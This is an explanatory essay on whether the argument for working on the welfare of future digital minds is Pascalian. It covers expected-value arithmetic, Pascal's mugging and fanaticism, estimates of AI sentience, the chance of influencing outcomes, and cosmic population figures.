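# Astronomical stakes and tiny probabilities in the case for work on digital minds

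## What is the argument from future digital minds, and why is it called Pascalian?

The argument from future digital minds holds that people should start working now on the treatment of computer-based minds, because most of the minds that will ever exist may be of that kind. If so, even a very small chance of improving their treatment could be worth more, on average, than guaranteed help to people alive today. The argument circulates mostly among philosophers and in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to help others most. Critics liken it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger's unlikely promise of a vast reward seems to make it rational to hand over one's wallet.

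A digital mind is a conscious or otherwise morally significant individual whose mental states arise from the activity of a computer system. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, reserve the term for conscious individuals, meaning those that it feels like something to be. Saad, in *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, applies it to any AI system with enough of a chance of mattering morally to deserve some precautionary concern, even if the system in fact feels nothing. Writers usually base moral significance on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Bostrom, in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, gives a small pyramid of pebbles as an example of something without sentience. Someone who kicks it over may wrong the person who stacked it, but cannot wrong the pebbles, because they cannot feel pain and have no preferences. Digital minds work, or AI welfare work,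 is research, policy and advocacy meant to make the treatment of present or future digital minds go well.

In decision theory, a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 1-in-100 chance of saving 500 lives therefore has an expected value of five lives. Expected value theory is the view that the option with the higher expected value is better. On this view, the gamble is better than saving four people for certain, even though it will most likely save nobody.

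### The argument, premise by premise

In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Almost all the beings that anyone should expect to exist are digital, and on average their lives will hold far more welfare than other lives.
2. If that is true of some kind of being, then the fate of that kind matters more than the fate of all the others.
3. So the fate of digital beings matters more than the fate of everyone else.

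Most of the dispute concerns the first premise, which rests on claims from engineering and astronomy. Computing has become far cheaper over time, so if digital minds are possible at all, they should eventually be cheap to make. Nearly all the matter and energy within civilisation's eventual reach lies away from Earth, and turning it into computers is much easier than turning it into habitats where animals can breathe. The population of digital minds could also grow fast, because software is easy to copy. Mogensen and colleagues expect that, given commercial incentives to build conscious systems and no restraints, it could explode soon after the first ones appear. Estimates of the eventual total run as high as 10^58 lives.

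In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2022) describe large populations as only one of several ways digital minds might get more benefit than humans from the same resources. Electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might live through many human lifetimes in a few hours. Its designers might also give it more intense pleasures, or more intense pains, than any that evolution produced.

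The word "expect" in the first premise refers to an expected number, which is a possible number of beings multiplied by its probability. A large enough possible population can therefore outweigh the present one even for someone who thinks it unlikely to come about. Advocates claim that even a 1% chance of a vast digital population would be an enormous deal. If that population would be a quintillion (10^18) times as large as humanity, for example, a 1% chance of it makes the expected number of digital minds 10^16 times the number of humans. Someone who cares more about humans than about machines would then have to value a digital life at less than one part in 10^16 of a human life for humans to carry more total weight.

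If a vast digital population is coming anyway, its members can live well or badly, and that difference matters even if creating them benefits no one. The argument therefore does not depend on there being a moral reason to bring happy beings into existence, which many people doubt.

The argument so far is not Pascalian, because a 1% chance is not tiny. People insure their houses against smaller risks. But its conclusion is only about whose fate matters most, and a donor needs to know what a donation will do. The post *Making AI welfare an EA priority requires justifications*, written from within effective altruism, objects that an issue is not a priority just because it might be very large in scale. The argument also needs the premise that present work can change how digital minds fare. Advocates support this premise by arguing that their treatment is far from settled. People will probably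 look after human interests in any case, but digital minds could be treated in ways ranging from slavery to equal regard, and humanity has a poor record with beings unlike itself.

Some advocates go on to put a figure on a single donation. A dollar to Eleos AI, an organisation that works on AI consciousness and welfare, might be equivalent in expectation to sparing millions or even billions of digital minds from torture, given how many there could be and how long the effects of early work might last. That figure is not a measurement. If the future holds 10^20 digital minds and the credence in their sentience is 0.1, a dollar spares a million of them in expectation provided that it has a chance of 10^-13 of rescuing them all. If the future holds 10^58, a chance of 10^-51 is enough. Nobody has evidence that could tell a chance of 10^-51 from zero, or from a chance a billion times larger. (One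 can think Eleos worth funding without any of this, on the modest ground that the treatment of digital minds is an important subject.)

### The argument as a product

Written out, the value of a piece of digital minds work is a product of four factors:

expected benefit = population multiplier × welfare at stake per mind × credence in sentience × probability of influence

The population multiplier is the estimated number of future digital minds. The welfare at stake is how much better off each of them would be if treated well rather than badly. The probability of influence is the chance that this piece of work changes which treatment they get.

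Take an illustrative case, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A foundation can make a grant that will surely save 200 people, or it can spend the same money on digital minds work. Suppose that 10^20 digital minds will exist and that the credence in their sentience is 0.1. Suppose also that the work has a probability of 10^-12, one in a trillion, of securing good treatment for all of them, and that good treatment is worth as much to each as a saved life is to a human. Then the expected benefit is

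10^20 × 1 × 0.1 × 10^-12 = 10^7

or ten million lives, against 200. The speculative grant wins by a factor of 50,000. Yet the probability that it helps anyone at all is only 0.1 × 10^-12, or one in ten trillion. The foundation would be letting 200 people die, almost certainly for nothing.

The ranking holds even if the numbers change a lot. With the other factors fixed, the probability of influence could fall from 10^-12 to 10^-15 and the work would still be worth 10,000 lives in expectation. It would only equal the sure grant at a probability of 2 × 10^-17. This robustness appeals to the argument's supporters but makes critics suspicious, because an argument that holds under almost any amount of doubt no longer seems to depend on the evidence.

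Multiplying the factors is legitimate only if each is estimated taking the earlier ones as given, and here the factors may well depend on one another. A future with 10^20 minds is probably further off than one with a billion, and more people and institutions will act in the meantime, so any single grant made today should have less influence on it. If the probability of influence halves whenever the population doubles, population size no longer affects the product. The case for astronomical stakes therefore also requires the probability of influence to shrink more slowly than the population grows.

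The product also leaves out the chance that digital minds work does harm. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, warns that early advocacy could politicise the subject or provoke a backlash, with extremely bad net effects. Mogensen and colleagues add that people may come to attribute moral status to systems that lack it, and then waste effort on software with no more inner life than a laptop. Concern for the most advanced AI systems could also make it harder to keep those systems safe, which would raise the risk of a catastrophe. The last factor should therefore be the probability that the work improves the treatment of digital minds minus the probability that it worsens it by a similar amount.

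If the chance of improvement in the foundation's case stays at 10^-12 and the chance of harm is 0.9 × 10^-12, the expected benefit drops to a million lives. If the chance of harm is instead 1.1 × 10^-12, the same grant leads to an expected loss of a million lives. The choice between funding the work and paying to stop it then depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody has measured. Knowing the size of the population for certain would not help, because a larger population increases the possible loss and the possible gain in the same proportion.

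### From Pascal's wager to fanaticism

The complaint that an argument is Pascalian refers to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued for believing in God. If God exists, belief earns an infinite reward, while the worldly costs and pleasures at stake are finite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite, so belief has the higher expected value however improbable God may be. The philosopher Bartha attributes the wager's lasting fascination to the fact that the infinite reward outweighs all worldly pleasure even after being discounted for a tiny probability. Ian Hacking, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

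Infinity also weakens the wager. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards only atheists, and since all the rewards are infinite, none outweighs the rest. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) showed that a similar problem arises without infinity. A stranger threatens to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The victims in the original mugging are therefore digital minds. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

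The threat works because such a large number can be described briefly. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for setting initial probabilities, under which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. Adding 3^^^^3 to the threat takes few bits, so it lowers the threat's probability only a little while making the expected number of victims enormous. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the rule would make decisions that depended on whatever tiny differences remained between tiny probabilities. He offered no solution and said that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

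*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet now in exchange for a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal grants a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal reasonably replies that the larger the sum, the less likely the mugger is to own it. The mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any finite quantity of happiness, which removes the natural ceiling on what he could offer. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days, which gives an expected return of 100 happy days for the one he gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics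 and hands over the wallet.

The foundation's choice has the same form as Pascal's, a modest certain loss against a tiny chance of a huge finite gain. Its one-in-ten-trillion chance of helping anyone is a thousand times larger than the chance Pascal grants the mugger, though only because of the numbers chosen for the example. The mugger's promise rests on his word, and he profits if Pascal believes it. The hope for digital minds rests on physics and the economics of computing, which anyone can inspect and which would look the same if nobody were asking for donations. But inspection has not produced a figure for the probability of influence, so the donor is nearly as uncertain on this point as Pascal. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Pascal's mugging*, cautions that the label requires very small probabilities as well as very high stakes, and that people sometimes apply it to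 high stakes alone. Whether it fits digital minds work therefore depends on how small the real chances are.

The general principle that seems to have led Pascal to hand over his wallet is called fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a gamble which yields V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, since any V greater than v/ε is large enough. For the foundation, v is 200 lives and ε is 10^-13, so the gamble is better once more than 2 × 10^15 lives are at stake, and 10^20 is well above that.

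Wilkinson's leading example is also about digital minds. In Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, a donor has $2,000 to give. The money will certainly prevent one death from malaria if it is spent on bednets. It could instead fund speculative research with a minute chance of showing how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and so of bringing infinitely many blissful computed lives into existence. Expected value theory would favour the research even if the chance were 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that he instinctively recoils from this conclusion, but argues that rejecting fanaticism has even worse consequences. The argument doesn't require infinitely many lives, since a large enough finite number gives the same result. Dropping the view that value is simply the total of welfare in all lives does little to avoid the conclusion,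 because most rival theories of value also allow outcomes of unlimited worth and so permit similar gambles.

Fanaticism is a claim about every probability above zero, while the foundation faces only one. Someone could fund the digital minds work at a probability of 10^-13 and still refuse Dyson's Wager at 10^-100, so funding the work doesn't make them a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense. Rejecting fanaticism doesn't by itself settle whether to make the grant either, because it leaves open how small a probability must be before one should refuse the gamble.

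### Existence, sentience and influence

When critics call the chance of success tiny, they may doubt that the minds will exist, that they will be sentient, or that today's work will make a difference to them. Each doubt lowers the work's expected value, but different evidence bears on each, and each spreads the risk differently.

The expected number of future minds can conceal doubt about whether they will exist. The foundation's example stipulated 10^20 minds. A 1% chance of 10^22 minds gives the same expected number and the same ten million lives, but the chance that the grant helps anyone falls from 10^-13 to 10^-15. Expected value theory treats the two cases alike, but a theory that discounts very small probabilities may not. The vast population might fail to appear because civilisation collapses or never leaves Earth. Mogensen and colleagues note that the designs which produce consciousness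 could also turn out to have little commercial value, so that digital minds exist but remain rare. The forum post *A crux against AI sentience work for long term future* suggests that civilisation will probably solve basically all the problems that need solving within its first few million years, and that only a very small fraction of future intelligence will ever work on settling space. If that is right, the overworked digital labourer whom AI welfare work tends to imagine may be rare in the long run, even if computers fill the galaxy.

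Whether digital minds would be sentient is a separate question, because a future could contain many systems that talk and plead like people but feel nothing. Under some theories of consciousness, digital systems cannot be conscious. The post *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* describes how society could get this wrong if experts fail to agree and the public, judging by behaviour, mistakes systems that only act conscious for conscious ones. Multiplying the number of systems by the probability that they are sentient also hides the possibility that either all of them are sentient or none are. A credence of 0.1 that 10^20 systems are sentient gives an expected 10^19 sentient minds, but the most likely number may be zero, since none would be sentient if consciousness requires living tissue. Some philosophers would give this doubt less weight because they think a system with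 its own desires or goals could matter morally even without experience.

Influence is the smallest factor in the foundation's calculation and the only one that concerns the foundation's own conduct. Birnbaum initially thought digital minds might be a top priority, but left a conference on AI consciousness more sceptical about the available ways to influence the outcome than about the stakes. If the treatment of digital minds centuries from now depends on the institutions and AI systems of that time, it is unclear how a paper written today could affect it. Later researchers, some of them perhaps AIs with better tools, would probably rediscover any fundamental insight. The hopeful reply is that a society might lock in the norms it sets early for digital minds, much as factory farming became entrenched before many people had thought seriously about it. Toby, who announced a week-long debate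 on AI welfare on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, thought that people might have only decades to argue against creating digital minds, and not much longer to argue for decent treatment if they arrive.

Even if lock-in is real, a single grant would have only a small influence on it. Suppose the whole field has a 1-in-1,000 chance of setting lasting norms, and one small grant supplies a billionth of that chance. The grant's chance of influencing those norms is then 10^-12, the figure in the example. A donor can therefore be fairly hopeful about the field and still have only a tiny chance of making a difference. Now suppose someone has a credence of 0.01 that the minds will exist, 0.01 that they would then be sentient, and 0.01 that the work would then help them. The joint probability is one in a million, so moderate doubt on all three points is not enough by itself to make the argument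 Pascalian.

### A case without astronomical numbers

Some people who work on digital minds do not rely on the far future to justify it. Saad gives the cosmic figures but says in a footnote that they do not motivate his own work, because the near-term considerations are reason enough. Those considerations concern hardware that companies are already building. Saad argues that if a sentient AI system appears by about 2035, there will plausibly be enough computing power to run systems whose interests match those of at least millions of humans. He and Lucius Caviola also surveyed experts on how fast the welfare capacity of such systems would grow, assuming that the first arrives by 2040 and comes from machine learning. The answers suggest that the systems' combined capacity would overtake humanity's five to ten years after the first one arrives.

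Birnbaum likewise separates work that aims at near-term digital minds from work that aims at the far future, and the choice makes a large difference to the product. If the number of minds is a billion instead of 10^20, and the credence in sentience stays at 0.1 and the value of a life is as before, the work needs a two-in-a-million probability of influence to match a grant that is certain to save 200 people. Small probabilities like this are familiar, and evidence about laws, companies and public opinion could bear on this one.

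If the sum includes 10^20 minds, digital minds work outranks nearly every other cause before anyone has looked at the details. The near-term case loses this advantage because it counts only a billion minds, so the work has to be weighed against other causes, such as animal welfare. By Birnbaum's count, people slaughter around 450 billion shrimp every year, and for now he considers the evidence of sentience stronger for animals than for machines.

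## Are the chances of AI sentience and of changing the outcome really tiny?

Most published estimates of the chance that digital minds could be sentient are much too high to call tiny. The chance that current work will change how those minds fare is much harder to estimate, and for a single grant it may be tiny.

### Multiplying the doubts about sentience

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) say in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that it is reasonable to give a 90% chance that sentience is enough for moral standing, a 50% chance that certain computations are enough for sentience, and a 50% chance that some AI systems will be capable of those computations by about 2035. If the three are independent, the chance that some AI systems will matter morally by then because they are sentient is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. The chance that some will matter morally for any reason could be higher, since a system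 might also matter because it has goals of its own.

They then imagine a pessimist who gives each claim only a 25% chance. The product is 0.0156, which they round to 2%, and they argue that this is still a serious risk. They allow that people could debate whether to ignore a chance of one in a hundred million, but they compare a chance of one in a hundred to the chance of another pandemic, which they say governments are right to prepare for.

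The inputs are only illustrations, and the result depends on assuming that the claims are independent. If three claims each have a 25% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 0 to 25%, depending on how they are linked. But the argument about the far future doesn't need the third claim, which sets a deadline. Someone who cares about minds that may exist in a million years needs only the first two, and the chance that both are true is 45% on the figures that Long and colleagues favour and about 6% on the pessimist's.

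Sebo and Long (2023) argue in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. They reason that people already accept a duty to consider small risks of serious harm. Drunk driving is wrong, for example, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. They call the threshold conservative because it is higher than the one they would choose themselves, and they think the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030 is far above it.

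If a being crosses this threshold, its interests count for something, but how much they count against everyone else's remains open. Multiplying each possible harm by its probability gives a being at the threshold a thousandth of the weight of one that is certainly conscious. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) takes up the threshold and proposes a scheme that ties obligations to the strength of the evidence, under which ordinary language models call for little more than documentation and further research. The threshold concerns only the chance that there is someone to help, not the chance that an attempt to help will work.

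### Expert forecasts and a statistical model

The expert survey mentioned earlier, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), also asked whether digital minds will exist at all. Its 67 respondents, surveyed in February and March 2025, were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey counted only conscious systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a human. The median answers were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, 73% that anyone will ever create one, and 50% that one will exist by 2050.

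Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and their own professional contacts, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Consistent with that, the digital minds researchers gave a median 50.5% chance of a digital mind by 2040 and the AI specialists 50%, while the academics gave 35% and the forecasters 15%. There were only seven forecasters, too few for their median to be strong evidence. Caviola and Saad compare their results with a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median answers were 25% for AI with subjective experience by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Their own respondents gave 20% for 2030 and 65% for 2100.

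Long and colleagues cite two older surveys. When researchers asked members of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness whether machines could ever be conscious, only 3% gave a flat no. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious.

A biased sample could explain a median of 90% rather than 40%, but it is much harder to see how it could turn a one-in-a-billion chance into 90%. But nobody has ever confirmed a case of machine consciousness, so these experts have had no chance to learn whether their judgements are accurate. The argument also needs digital minds to be more than possible in principle. The respondents thought that brain simulations were the systems most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first digital minds would probably come from machine learning. Even if the future contains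 many computers, very few of them might be of a kind that can feel.

Shiller, Clatterbuck, Duffy and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, have tried to replace overall impressions with a structured calculation, described in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). Their model covers 13 stances on what consciousness requires and over 200 indicators that bear on them. For each stance, it starts from a prior probability of one in six that a system is conscious and then updates on the indicators. For large language models from 2024, the evidence raised the probability on four stances and lowered it on the other nine. The median results ranged from 0.02 on two stances, one of which looks for resemblance to living things, to 0.57 on a stance that looks for cognitive complexity. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains the split by the level at which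 each theory locates consciousness, with language models scoring high on theories about cognition and low on theories about biology. The paper recommends spreading one's credence over several levels.

The Rethink Priorities team cautions against taking the figures too seriously, because the prior is largely arbitrary. A prior of one in six is odds of 1 to 5, so the evidence must have multiplied the odds by about 6.6 where the result was 0.57, and divided them by about ten where it was 0.02. The same evidence applied to a prior of one in a thousand would give results between 0.01% and 0.7%. A sceptic who started at one in a billion would end within a factor of about ten of that. So the model neither refutes nor supports starting with a tiny credence. It also describes systems that newer ones have long since overtaken, and machines in the far future may resemble neither.

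### Biological views and unreliable estimates

People who start with a low probability of AI sentience usually do so because they think consciousness depends on biology. Some philosophers hold that consciousness is a biological process, so no computer could have it, whatever program it ran. Others make the weaker claim that it depends on features that only living tissue has in practice, such as certain electrical oscillations, or that today's chips lack, such as analogue computation. Only the stronger view rules out sentient machines for good, because a civilisation with a million years to design hardware might well build machines with the missing features.

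Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend the stronger view. They imagine a single power socket that can run either an AI that begs for its life or the incubator of a premature baby, and they would unplug the AI. On their theory, experience is a basic feature of reality, and a living body that maintains itself is the necessary physical sign of a subject who has it, so an AI can only imitate such a subject.

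The thought experiment does little to show that the chance of AI sentience is tiny, since someone who gave the AI a 20% chance of sentience might also save the baby. The argument therefore rests mostly on the metaphysical theory. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that observation cannot decide between such theories, and they prefer theirs because they find it simpler and more coherent. That may be a good reason to think that machines are probably not conscious. But a credence of one in a billion would require being 99.9999999% sure that some such theory is true, and philosophical arguments rarely justify that much confidence.

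In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) objects to relying on the estimates at all. A precautionary policy protects any system whose chance of sentience exceeds some threshold. But researchers disagree about what counts as a marker of consciousness, how much weight each marker should get, and whether markers developed for animals apply to machines. Every estimate therefore has a wide margin of error, and if that margin includes the threshold, nobody can tell whether the system qualifies for protection. For example, the results of the calculation from a prior of one in a thousand fall on both sides of Sebo and Long's threshold. McClelland doesn't expect this to improve, because science has made little progress on why any physical process should feel like something.

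Uncertainty about how much credence to give AI sentience is a serious problem for policies that use a threshold. It matters less for expected value calculations, which have no threshold. If the credence could be anything from 0.001 to 0.5, the expected benefit varies by a factor of 500, but a conclusion that holds by a margin of many powers of ten would still hold.

McClelland proposes replacing the question of whether an AI is conscious with the easier question of whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to the case of sharks, which lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart. Biologists can therefore rule out that sharks experience colour without knowing whether they experience anything. In the same way, an AI with no states that would feel good or bad cannot be sentient. He suggests that developers avoid building systems that have such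 states. Nobody would then need to find out what those systems enjoy, although the policy could require giving up a lot if advanced AI turns out to need such states.

### From "cannot be ruled out" to one per cent

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit in arguments about the far future. Someone using it defends a bold claim by pointing out that nobody can rule it out, gives it a probability of perhaps 1%, and relies on the enormous stakes to make it important. Thorstad replies that anyone can invent claims like this. He imagines a dictator named Carol who will torture all living beings for a very long time. Nobody can strictly rule her out, but 1% is too high a probability for her. People can tell countless detailed stories about the far future, and because most of these exclude one another, most must have very low probabilities. Anyone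 who gives one of them a substantial probability therefore needs some evidence. He adds that the gambit weakens with each use, because every uncertain claim multiplies the total by another small factor.

Thorstad was writing mainly about extinction risk, and his critics answered him on that subject. They were defending longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be the main consideration, or a major one, in deciding what to do now. They said he treated his own starting probabilities as the default, though other reasonable people start with different ones. They also defended the calculation that a 1% credence in enormous stakes can dominate the expected value. Others added that Carol is a far more specific hypothesis than the ones Thorstad attacks, and that nobody is working to bring her about, while many people want humanity to survive.

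The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 1% being reasonable. One sceptic imagined asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the second, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If 60% of them pick the right answer and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average answer is about the 45th power, which is absurd. Giving every option a fair share of credence can seem modest but produce a badly wrong estimate.

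Thorstad's criticism seems weak when applied to sentience. Whether a suitable computer could feel anything is a single yes-or-no question, with developed theories on both sides and some contested evidence. The criticism is much stronger against the claim that a paper written this year will improve the lives of minds in another galaxy, because that is one of a great many detailed scenarios, including some in which the paper makes things worse.

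### What could justify a figure for influence?

No survey has measured the probability of influence, so any estimate has to start from what advocates have achieved so far. Mikeda notes that academic work on precaution and animal sentience informed the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Kyle Fish, one of Long's co-authors, joined the AI company Anthropic in 2024, and it has since started a research programme on the welfare of its models. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that digital minds might arise from current development, and of no government with a plan for them. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have moved in the opposite direction by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI. So a few people can affect a company's policy, or help to shape a law, within a few years, but these cases are not evidence about what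 happens centuries later.

In January 2026 Birnbaum estimated that fewer than 50 people worked on digital minds full time, with funding probably in the low millions of dollars. He put AI safety at a few thousand people and a few hundred million dollars. In such a small field there may be important discoveries that nobody has yet looked for, and each newcomer adds a larger share of the total effort. But a field can also be small because there is little that anyone can do. Birnbaum notes that without reliable signs of what a system feels, if it feels anything, reformers cannot tell which changes would benefit it. Asking the system helps little, since a chatbot trained on human writing can play a contented tool or a suffering prisoner equally well. Uncertainty about sentience therefore lowers the probability of influence too. Birnbaum also suspects that public attitudes will shift once AI disrupts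 people's jobs, and that moral concern often collapses when it requires sacrifices. If so, commercial incentives would matter more than anything researchers publish now.

To affect the far future, early norms also have to last. If people have a 1% chance of overturning a given norm each century, its chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving a million years is about 2 × 10^-44. The argument therefore needs some mechanism that reduces the chance of reversal almost to zero. Factory farming, the usual example of a practice that became entrenched early, is only about a century old, so it can't show that norms last this long. If someone assumes a 1% chance that such a mechanism exists, the norm's chance of lasting a million years rises to about 1%, almost entirely because of that assumption. Thorstad wants evidence for numbers of this kind.

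During the Effective Altruism Forum's 2024 debate on AI welfare, some participants described how lock-in might happen. If developers build very powerful AI that reliably obeys orders, the few people who control it could dictate what the future contains. They might treat digital minds better if they had already come across the case for doing so. One opponent found this implausible. He argued that these people would have superintelligent advisers and plenty of time before they settled anything permanently, so they would have to be very rushed or very foolish to get it wrong. He also thought that the present causes of possible AI suffering, such as the training of chatbots, have little to do with what will determine how minds across the universe are treated. He concluded that research on digital welfare could wait.

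The defenders replied that rival powers racing to claim space might be rushed. Leaders with no interest in ethics might never ask for moral advice, and an obedient AI would help them only in the ways they wanted. An AI could also be brilliant at engineering and poor at philosophy. If these replies are right, they favour work that influences future leaders before they take power. Later AIs could probably reproduce most research findings, but they couldn't change what those leaders had already heard and come to care about.

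One can estimate the field's chance of making a lasting difference by breaking it into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lasting settlement occurs while today's norms still matter, a 10% chance that the people who make it would otherwise treat digital minds badly, and a 10% chance that the present field changes their decision. The field then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a lasting difference. These figures are invented, though each concerns something people can at least argue about. Someone who put every step at one in a thousand would get one in a billion, and nobody could use the historical record to show that either estimate was wrong.

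### One grant and the whole field

The 2024 debate was about whether AI welfare as a whole should be a priority for effective altruism. The organisers defined a priority as receiving at least 5% of the movement's unrestricted talent and funding. A critic estimated in a forum post that this would take about $49 million a year and 449 people. Another participant thought 449 was much too high, since most effective altruists have other jobs, and suggested between 67 and 114. The critic also objected that possible scale alone does not make a cause a priority, and pointed out that the money would come from causes such as animal welfare, where donors can check whether it is working.

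One defender answered that a problem is worth taking seriously if its scale could be huge and people might be able to do something about it. He wished that people had lobbied against intensive farming in the 1880s or the 1930s, before it was established. A third participant said that advocates should either explain how the work would improve the long-term future or estimate how much suffering it would prevent per dollar, and that nobody that week had attempted the estimate. The defender replied that work on AI safety had begun without a detailed account of how a disaster would happen. The critic thought this counted against that work.

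They disagreed less in practice than this suggests. The defender conceded that the field could not absorb $50 million a year and that so much money might easily make things worse. The critic was happy for a few researchers to have funding. Neither had a figure for the probability that the work would change the outcome, but they didn't need one to agree on funding at that modest scale.

In the earlier example, a small grant's share of the field's chance of success was an assumed figure, one billionth. The field's total spending gives a basis for estimating that share. Suppose again that the field has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a lasting difference, and that people will spend $10 billion on it before the question is settled. A grant of $10,000 is a millionth of that, so on average its chance of making the difference is one in a billion. If only the first $10 million matters, because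 early work sets the direction, the same grant's average chance is one in a million. A particular grant might do better than average by funding something that everyone else has overlooked, or achieve nothing because someone else would have paid for the same work.

A programme can be sensible even though every grant in it is a long shot. A donor can credit their grant with only part of the field's chance of success, since most of the field will exist whether or not they give.

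The credence in sentience makes little difference to the donor's position. If the chance of influence is one in a billion, the chance of helping anyone who can feel is about one in two billion with a 45% credence in sentience, and about one in 16 billion with the pessimist's 6%. Even proof that digital minds would be sentient would raise this chance only to one in a billion. In the foundation's case from the previous section, such proof would raise it from one in ten trillion to one in a trillion. Evidence about whether early norms last could change these figures much more, because estimates of the probability that they do differ by many powers of ten.

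## How far should estimates of vast digital populations be trusted?

Figures such as 10^54 or 10^58 future minds are reasonable estimates of how many minds the reachable universe could power, but they are a poor guide to how many will exist. When people calculate expected values from these figures, the results depend almost entirely on the most extreme scenario they take seriously.

### From stars to minds

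The figure of 10^58 comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that has since appeared online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. Bostrom first estimates that self-copying probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could get to about 2 × 10^20 stars before the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. If a tenth of those stars have a habitable planet, and each planet holds a billion people for a billion years, there is room for about 10^35 human lives of a century each.

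Counting digital minds raises the total by a factor of 10^23. Bostrom imagines surrounding each star with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would capture about 10^26 watts from a star like the Sun. Computers close to the thermodynamic limit of efficiency could use this power to perform 10^47 operations per second. Computers powered by 10^20 stars for some 10^18 seconds would perform 10^85 operations. Bostrom assumes that emulating a human brain typically takes 10^18 operations per second, so a century of experience takes roughly 10^27 operations. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

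Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, derives his figure of 10^54 from energy rather than computation. He assumes that a digital mind needs as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, and that 1% of starlight powers such minds.

| Step | Bostrom | Newberry |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^20 | 10^21 |
| Power used per star | 10^26 watts | 10^24 watts |
| Power per mind | about 0.001 watts | 20 watts |
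| Minds per star at one time | 10^29 | about 10^23 |
| Duration in centuries | about 3 × 10^8 | 10^10 |
| Total lives | 10^58 | 10^54 |

Most of the gap comes from the power needed per mind. Bostrom's figures imply that a mind could run on about a thousandth of a watt, 20,000 times less than a brain uses. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cosmic endowment* also uses different inputs from Bostrom's. It assumes 10^42 operations per second for each star, 100,000 times fewer than he does, and 10^16 for each mind, a hundred times fewer. It calls the estimate for a mind "handwavy" because nobody knows how much computation it takes to imitate a synapse faithfully.

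Newberry describes his report as a working draft that likely contains errors, and some are easy to find. He gives the expected lifespan of a galactic civilisation as 2.5 trillion years, but later uses 50 trillion. He also considers a very sceptical reader who gives humanity a 1-in-10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. He says this reader should still expect 10^28 future lives, but the inputs he lists multiply to about 10^23. This 100,000-fold discrepancy doesn't change his conclusion, because 10^23 lives is also an enormous future.

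### Welfare per mind

These totals count lives like human ones, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that a digital life could contain far more welfare. Shulman and Bostrom reason that evolution selected more strongly for intense pain than for intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them much. Engineers would not face this constraint and might build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst torments. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, high welfare would be even easier to produce, because a designer could give a mind desires that are already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

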